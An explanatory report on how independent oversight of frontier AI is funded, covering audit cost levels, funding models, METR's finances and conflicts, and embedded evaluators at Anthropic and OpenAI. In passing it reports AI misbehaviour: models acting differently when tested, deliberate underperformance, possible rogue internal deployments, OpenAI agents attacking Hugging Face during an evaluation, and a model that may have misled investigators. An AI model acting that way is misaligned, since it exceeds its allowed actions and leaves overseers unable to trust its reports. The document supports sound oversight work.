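# Paying for independent oversight of frontier AI without reliable public funding

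## What outside evaluation of frontier AI involves, what it costs and who could pay

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Third-party evaluation is the testing of such a model, or of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. A few nonprofits specialise in it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much AI systems can do on their own, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Some governments, notably those of Britain and the United States, run their own institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the field probably employs only a few hundred people full time.

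Participation is still mostly voluntary for developers. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the document signalled no regulation for now. Illinois law, however, will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

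Outside oversight of frontier AI has no settled source of funding. Donors, developers and governments each pay part of the cost, and any of them can stop. Older industries such as pollution control, company auditing and nuclear power have faced the same difficulty. Whether outside oversight of AI can last without substantial public money or volunteer labour depends first on what the work involves and what it costs.

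### From model tests to audits

In the simplest evaluations, evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying or straying outside an assigned task. Specialist groups such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan try to break the safeguards around a model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says outside evaluation can confirm a developer's claims, add methodological independence and supply expertise the developer lacks.

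To do this well, an evaluator needs people who know the field under test, because most programmers can't judge, as a biologist can, whether an answer would help in a laboratory. It also needs enough computing power to run the tests many times and more access than an ordinary customer gets. A chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request reveals little about what the model could do without safeguards, so evaluators ask for a version with them removed. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as the public. The evaluator also needs the right to publish, because otherwise the developer can keep the findings from outsiders.

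Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Outsiders can also review a developer's risk report, checking whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its models pose little danger. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, examining the company's methods, evaluation results and description of its safeguards. Reviewers depend more on documents, including some the public never sees, than on computing power. For example, METR has read an unredacted safety document to tell outsiders whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each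 company, rather than each model, for the risk of losing control of AI.

An audit goes further. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company, because even an accurate review of the flagship product can miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. They write that nothing fully met this definition yet, but they count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give.

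| Level | Length | Access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface; some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
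| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the system's internals; safety documents; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in unsampled systems; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
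| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In early 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

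One of their conditions for AAL-3 is that someone other than the audited company must pay. Anyone who wants high assurance therefore has to find another source of funding first.

### What makes up the cost

If these estimates are right, the total cost is modest. One AAL-2 audit for each of six developers would cost about $6 million a year, and six AAL-3 audits at, say, $4 million each would cost $24 million. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute alone reports £66 million in annual funding. The total would rise if every new model triggered its own audit, but cost does not look like the main obstacle.

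Salaries are probably the largest cost. An evaluator has to hire machine-learning engineers and specialists in biology, security or company governance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a study of the economics of AI measurement, suggests that market rates may underpay elite evaluators for the social value of their work. Computing power comes next, for running the tests and repeating them when a result looks odd. Someone also has to write the tests, find people to solve them to provide a human score for comparison, and keep them secret so that no developer trains on them. Access adds the cost of secure rooms or monitored laptops, and of lawyers' time, since developers and evaluators negotiate almost every contract separately.

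Testing is the part of evaluation whose cost most clearly grows as models improve. METR's measure of autonomy relied on tasks that mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. By late 2025 frontier models could complete many of them, and METR was building longer ones. Calibrating a task that takes a skilled person a working week requires about five times as much paid human time as calibrating one that takes a day, and fewer people can do the task. Expert judgement becomes more expensive for the same reason. Evaluators also need more effort to bring out what stronger models can do and to catch deliberate underperformance, and each update to a model makes earlier findings go out of date sooner.

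Some costs should fall, because automation can take over part of the testing and auditors can reuse a secure test environment once it is built. Brundage and colleagues are unsure that this will lower the total cost, because higher stakes may justify using more computing power on each audit.

Much of the growing cost is for things an evaluator must keep between jobs: a team, a stock of tests and machines to run them on. METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines evaluation capacity in Africa, argues that project grants can produce good individual evaluations but are poorly suited to maintaining permanent capacity. None of the organisations it examined documented having dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years all at once. Kenya's AI safety institute had the team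 and the mandate but no publicly documented dedicated computing.

### Who could pay

Today evaluators live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Every alternative has a weakness of its own.

Donations let evaluators avoid taking developers' money, but donors are few and tend to give for short periods. In an early 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years, which suits a project better than an institution. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". Donor money may also depend indirectly on the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI list on the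 stock market, and The Next Web concluded that money for scrutiny would then rise and fall with the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. An evaluator's own reserves can also be tied to the industry. The research group Epoch AI discloses on its *Support Us* page that it holds part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

The evaluated company could pay, since it has the money and a direct use for the results, but it could also choose a lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when developers can choose among evaluators, the evaluators have an incentive to report favourably to win repeat business.

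Pooling industry money makes a tester less dependent on any one company. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would contribute to, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first capital. If the pool is voluntary, a company can stay out and still benefit from any public confidence the others have paid for, and a contributor that dislikes a finding can leave. Locking the money in a trust helps for a while. Meta set up an irrevocable trust with $130 million to cover six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against content decisions on Meta's platforms. The board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

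Firms cannot opt out of a levy, which is a compulsory charge that the law reserves for oversight. Kalkar and colleagues favour a levy in which a fund administrator collects the fees, selects the evaluator and pays it. Developers and evaluators have no say in governing the administrator. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support a large expansion of auditing. The weakness of a levy is political, because a legislature has to pass it and keep it in place while the firms that pay it have a strong incentive to lobby over its size.

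The state could pay for evaluation out of taxes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues for this, treating evaluation as a public good on a par with national measurement laboratories. Public funding doesn't require developers' consent, but it can change with elections and budget rounds, and public pay scales make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. Kalkar and colleagues cite political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as reasons it may be wise to keep even the body that licenses evaluators at some distance from government.

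Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they should want accurate tests, and Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention for that reason. But some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Business customers could also contribute, especially in regulated sectors. But each would rather rely on a test that someone else has bought, and a test that covers what a bank needs to know about a model may leave out dangers to people who never deal with the bank.

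Volunteers, mostly academics and independent security researchers, cost almost nothing and have no client to please. They usually see only the public product, and nobody can require them to repeat their tests when the model changes. Some can't do the work without breaking a company's terms of use, which is why Brundage and colleagues ask for legal protection for good-faith research.

They do not recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives to payment by the audited company. But they want to see progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026.

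### Durability, independence and quality

Durability is a scheme's ability to keep doing its checks, at the same rigour, after a funder, a government or a member withdraws. A steady income helps with that, but it does not make the checks rigorous. Credit rating agencies, for example, had lasted for decades before the financial crisis of 2008, and issuers still pay them today. Before the crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give the top rating, so the agencies had little financial reason to turn a client down. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, securities built on risky subprime mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

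Independence means freedom from the evaluated company in money, in access and in what the evaluator may publish. An organisation can have one of these without the others. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that working with non-public models and using computing it does not fully pay for "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Free computing is in-kind support, meaning help other than cash, and can create dependence much as a fee does. The trade-off between access and independence may be sharper for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, because they can see its live internal systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have lacked this view.

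### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms for themselves. In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum: Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. The forum's new standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" on independence, access and transparency.

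Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay should not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds recusal to the list. Kalkar and colleagues cite a strict recusal rule from a 2025 text by Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and co-authors, which says that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold direct equity.

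Access includes time as well as the model, and AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The evaluator should also be free to decide what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour and what counts as failure. For transparency, the standard lists questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, and evaluators who adopt it can publish their answers.

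According to SecureBio's answers on Astra, an OpenAI model, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before release, but SecureBio cut back the scope of its assessment and got four. The standard could not lengthen the test, though it gave readers a figure to compare the four days with. Its rule on pay has a similar limit. A fixed fee removes the reward for a particular finding, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the client.

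### Where the money comes from now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, provides a first map of the funding. It covers every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and links each one to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per card. Many of the same outside evaluators work with several developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. The evaluators also share a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders.

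A field with few evaluators and few funders will look concentrated even if funding is allocated by chance, because some names must come up repeatedly. The paper therefore compares the concentration it observed with what chance alone would produce, and finds the real figure significantly higher. The method is like assigning the funding links at random many times and counting how often the result is as concentrated as the real one. Ruling out luck is useful but shows only a limited amount, since donors specialise and nobody expects them to give grants at random. The comparison cannot show whether concentrated funding has influenced any evaluator's findings, but it does suggest that the loss of one or two funders could affect several evaluators at once.

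The map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and that confidential contracts govern most of the work. A developer's payment to an unnamed evaluator would not show up on the map, and free computing may never be listed as funding. Foundations often publish their grants while companies rarely publish such contracts, so the map probably understates how much of the field's support comes from developers. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of effort, since four days of testing and four months of it can each appear as a single entry.

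## METR: evaluation paid for by donations

METR tests frontier models without charging the companies that build them. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022. It grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in 2023 that it would split off. Donors cover almost all of METR's costs, so its finances are useful evidence of how much independent oversight philanthropy can fund.

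### Who gives, and how much

METR's first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED. The group committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a joint project between RAND and METR. According to RAND (2024), RAND would contribute its knowledge of how people might misuse AI, and METR its knowledge of how far AI systems can act alone. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts METR's share at about $17 million.

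METR's tax filing for 2024, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists $13.6 million in contributions, or 99.7% of revenue. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with net assets of $5.4 million. The contributions are less than the Audacious grant, so METR can't have counted the whole grant as 2024 income. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would overstate METR's funding.

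In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times its contributions for all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to get an annual rate of $142 million. That rate is probably misleading, because donors often spread a commitment over several years and nothing suggests that METR will raise as much every six months.

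METR lists a fairly wide range of donors on its website. They include established American foundations (the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation), newer ones such as Schmidt Sciences and the Sijbrandij Foundation, and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Some money comes from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden funds that pool gifts from many donors, and some is given on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making programme. METR also gets a little public money. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR says this contract provides a small part of its income.

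METR refuses money from AI companies and has become stricter about gifts from their employees. In an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

### How long the money would last

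A charity's runway is how long its committed funds would last, calculated by dividing them by its yearly spending. METR's latest reported spending was $8.2 million in 2024. At that rate, $71 million would last 8.6 years.

That is surely too generous, because METR has grown since. A better guess at the current cost is $15 million a year, roughly the total that METR said its three main lines of work could use in 2026. Even this may be low, because 45 people earning $200,000 each would cost $9 million, and salaries made up only half of METR's spending in 2024.

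CNBC doesn't break down the $71 million by donor, so the table's calculation for losing the largest donor uses an assumed pledge of $17 million, as much as METR expected from the Audacious Project. The table is also based on the assumption that doubling the staff would double all other costs.

| Yearly cost today | All $71 million arrives | Largest donor leaves | Staff doubles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
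| $8.2 million | 8.6 years | 6.6 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |
| $15 million | 4.7 years | 3.6 years | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |

On these assumptions, METR could lose a big donor and still have time to find another. Doubling the staff would shorten the runway more than losing $17 million would. But if one donor had promised half of the $71 million, losing that donor would shorten the runway as much as doubling the staff.

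The calculation leaves out METR's reserves, which would lengthen the runway somewhat. It also assumes METR can spend every commitment on anything at any time, which may be wrong if donors pay in instalments or restrict their gifts to particular projects.

### Competing with developers for staff

METR's costs depend heavily on what AI companies pay their staff. Part of METR's job is to judge a developer's argument that its models are safe, and METR explains in the fundraising post that these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the company trained the model and built its safeguards. Developers would like to hire most of the people who can follow such details, so METR competes for staff with AI companies that are offering, in its words, "skyrocketing comp".

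In 2024 nobody on the tax filing's list of officers and key employees earned much more than $270,000, even counting pay from related organisations. METR also can't add shares to a salary, as a company can. If it raised the pay of 50 people by $100,000 each to keep them, it would spend another $5 million a year without doing any more evaluation. That would cut the runway in the second row of the table from 4.7 years to about 3.6, the same effect as losing the $17 million donor. As the AI industry gets richer, the same amount of scrutiny costs more, and donors have no particular reason to increase their giving to match.

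Money hasn't solved METR's hiring problem so far. In its fundraising post, METR described a shortage of researchers and engineers as its main constraint and said that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree. Barnes later told Business Insider, according to Business Standard, that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. It has grown from 30 people in the spring of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, to somewhat under 50 full-time staff by October. In its progress report for March to June, METR mentions hiring from top PhD programmes and turning some contractors into employees. But the companies it examines employ thousands. METR may have a long runway partly because it can't fill some jobs.

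### What METR still gets from the companies

METR refuses fees from the companies but still depends on them for access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter and charge for model use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided both. METR describes the tokens it uses as "significant" and spends them on research and engineering as well as on evaluations. Several companies have continued to give it free access even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. The Indian Express describes the arrangement as an exchange in which METR helps to test the companies' models and receives the tokens in return.

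With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for many of these tokens itself. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, because the company decides who gets access.

In its early work, METR had very little say over the terms of its evaluations. After testing GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, it insisted that nobody should describe it as having audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. It also had not seen the final version of GPT-4.

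METR had much better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a joint public report after the companies had decided which of their confidential information it could include. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

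None of the four companies had a right to approve the joint report. They received a draft for information a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR says in its progress report that the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

But METR also let every company leave silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. A fifth company could have started the process, read an unwelcome private report and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is. There is no sign that this happened in the pilot, but readers would not know if it had.

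METR openly says that it offered the exit because it relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the rest of the process's design and smaller decisions too. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. At companies' request, it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers, where it judged that they made little difference to the conclusions. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that later assessments should have clearer standards on disclosure.

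Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Leaving out the comparisons between companies is more serious, since a customer or legislator would want to know which company was the most careless. A larger grant wouldn't remove the pressure to do so, because METR would still need the companies' cooperation next time. Redactions have remained a problem since the pilot. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez says that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind a central estimate in a later METR report on the company, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement.

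Personal ties add to the dependence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that under the rules for financial auditors METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic. It also objects to a plan to place METR staff inside Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

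The comparison with auditors is fair for social ties, but the field is so small that a strict rule excluding everyone with friends at a developer might leave few people who could do the work. Gyges seems to be right about authority, and the silent exit is good evidence for its view.

### The cost of one investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to find out what the agents had done. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment from OpenAI. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided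 free for its models.

The investigators spent most of the credits on reading. They had planned for two days and had to cover about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Three people each reading one message a minute would need about ten working weeks, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading.

The credits cost far more than the people. Three researchers working for six days at roughly $1,000 a day each, which is about what METR's better-paid staff earned in 2024, would come to $18,000. Human readers might even have been cheaper than the model, at perhaps $150,000 for the messages alone, but the report would have come out months later. The $400,000 equals about 5% of everything METR spent in 2024. At its present level of funding METR could pay for an investigation like this itself, and ten of them a year would cost $4 million,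 more than a quarter of a $15 million budget. (OpenAI's own cost of running the model was presumably below the price it charges customers.)

Paying the bill would have solved only part of the problem. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to or deliberately misled them. Greenblatt called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

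METR could have used another company's model if OpenAI had let a competitor's system read its internal records. It could also have run an openly available model on its own machines, though that model would probably have been less capable. More human checking would help with either choice, but the shortage of staff limits it.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses company money can still depend on donors who own part of a company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a mid-2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, makes this charge about Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. Coefficient's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The article estimates that Coefficient has supplied 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding for AI safety since 2017. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married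 to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The article reports no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, but criticizes the lack of any mechanism to prevent such influence.

The article is mainly about three other organisations. Redwood Research has received about $25 million from Coefficient. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half of its operating revenue from Coefficient in 2022 and 2023. SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices, depends mostly on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The article treats METR as an exception, because Coefficient gave about $1.5 million to its predecessor in 2022 and METR has since looked for donors elsewhere. The article's figures need some care, because it gives $336 million first as Coefficient's total for AI safety and later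 as its total for all causes. TNW puts the total for all causes at about $7 billion.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass extended the charge to METR in a post on X that drew almost five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which support METR. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. According to Forbes, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

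Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. He told Semafor in a separate interview that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

The link Bass describes looks weak judging by METR's published donor list, which includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. But the list is incomplete, and it does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also backs. METR therefore has at least an indirect tie to Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

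Moskovitz's reply deals with personal gain, but a foundation that holds Anthropic shares can still give away more when the company does well. It is much less clear whether this would make an evaluator lenient. Donors to AI safety mostly give because they think AI is dangerous, and they might reward an alarming report more readily than a reassuring one. SaferAI's record fits either view, since SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates but has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7.

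The evidence that evaluators rely on too few donors is stronger than the evidence that donors have distorted anyone's findings. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. Its donors had not necessarily left, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised. Redwood used its savings to keep operating. Then in November 2025 a single funder, Coefficient, awarded it $36.6 million, enough to cover more than twelve years of spending at the 2024 rate.

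Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds tests for models, relies even more heavily on one funder. Epoch's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount add up to about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Its October 2026 grant was $22.7 million, ten times what all the other listed donors had given. Epoch also earns money from paid projects, including work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower. If Coefficient stopped giving, AI companies would be an obvious source of replacement money, but taking it would make Epoch more dependent on companies whose models it tests.

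Coefficient has said that AI safety needs more funders. Anthropic's employees may be the largest new group of them, and many plan to give away much of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* compares their giving with that of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose bankruptcy in 2022 led to demands that charities return grants. Gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares should be safe from such demands, even if the AI industry collapsed. METR's rule bars it from accepting this money while the donor works at a frontier company. The rule would be harder to apply to a pooled fund that mixed employees' gifts with other people's, and METR already gets part of its income from pooled funds.

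## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI models and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, as the blogger TheZvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Outsiders had worked inside developers before, but only briefly. In March METR published the results of a three-week visit in which a staff member looked for ways past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Amodei and Altman seemed to be promising something more lasting, with access close to an employee's.

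AI executives committed to less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document they signed on 29 September. Its signatories agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord did not specify how to conduct the reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. A company could arguably satisfy it with a reviewer who never saw an internal system. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

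### Two ways of paying at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 18 September. They come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Reuters reported that the work would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing "the importance and urgency of this work". According to CNBC, Anthropic said in its announcement that it didn't see this as a permanent solution: "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources."

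The nonprofits Anthropic was talking to, including METR, planned to pilot parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. METR now has six people at Anthropic. If each earns $200,000 a year and other costs equal the salaries, the team costs METR's donors about $2.4 million a year. Anthropic provides laptops and office space but pays no fee.

Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership to sell its Claude models to large companies through Accenture. It included a dedicated Accenture business group, Claude training for about 30,000 of Accenture's staff and a joint investment in a centre for designing new products. Accenture confirmed the deal runs for three years but wouldn't disclose its value, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*.

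A month later Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. In October Reuters still quoted him as the head of Faculty. If he holds both jobs, he is in charge of evaluating Claude while helping run a company that sells it. NPR found that the press releases announcing the evaluation did not mention the potential conflict.

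Anthropic's fee is a reasonable concern, because payment by the audited company biased pollution auditors in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. But the sales partnership may be the bigger problem. Accenture could lose customers after a damaging report on Claude, and the training of those 30,000 people would become a worse investment. Moving Faculty's fee into a pooled fund, as Anthropic favours in the long run, would leave that incentive in place.

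### Negotiating the right to publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

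The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. This concern is serious and hard to separate from the safety question, because details of how a company trained a model can be useful both to a competitor and to anyone judging the model's risks. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

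Both measures would have drawbacks. An engineer might not speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would stop evaluation organizations from assigning the same scarce staff to both. METR would need 36 people, most of its staff, to place six at each of the accord's six signatories.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from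 publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause is normal in technology contracts, but it gives a company considerable power if almost everything an evaluator sees is confidential.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR had already argued in the summer that outsiders investigating a serious incident should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, The Decoder reported. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication of assessments, and disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted its researchers to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying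 the same question.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, as part of a system with three tiers. Reuters and UA.News give the main terms.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who approves publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | The evaluator decides | Anthropic can redact; the evaluator can object publicly |
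| Third (METR) | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see them | The evaluator decides | Anthropic can redact narrow categories; METR can object publicly |

METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can also have these, among other things, cut from a report.

Suppose METR learns that a training run continued after a failed safety check, and its draft describes both the failure and part of the model's design. Anthropic can require METR to remove the design details, but it can't veto the finding. METR may then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself. Neither report mentions an outside body that can overrule Anthropic, so its decision stands unless it reconsiders because of the publicity.

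This is a considerable improvement on METR's early evaluations, when it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Rodriguez says Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind a central estimate in one METR report. If Anthropic did this again, METR could now object publicly, but without the missing evidence readers would still have to take the estimate on trust.

SecureBio, in the weaker first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic must approve the review before publication, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A trial period makes sense for a company sharing confidential material with a new partner, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the company that will decide whether to expand its access and publication rights.

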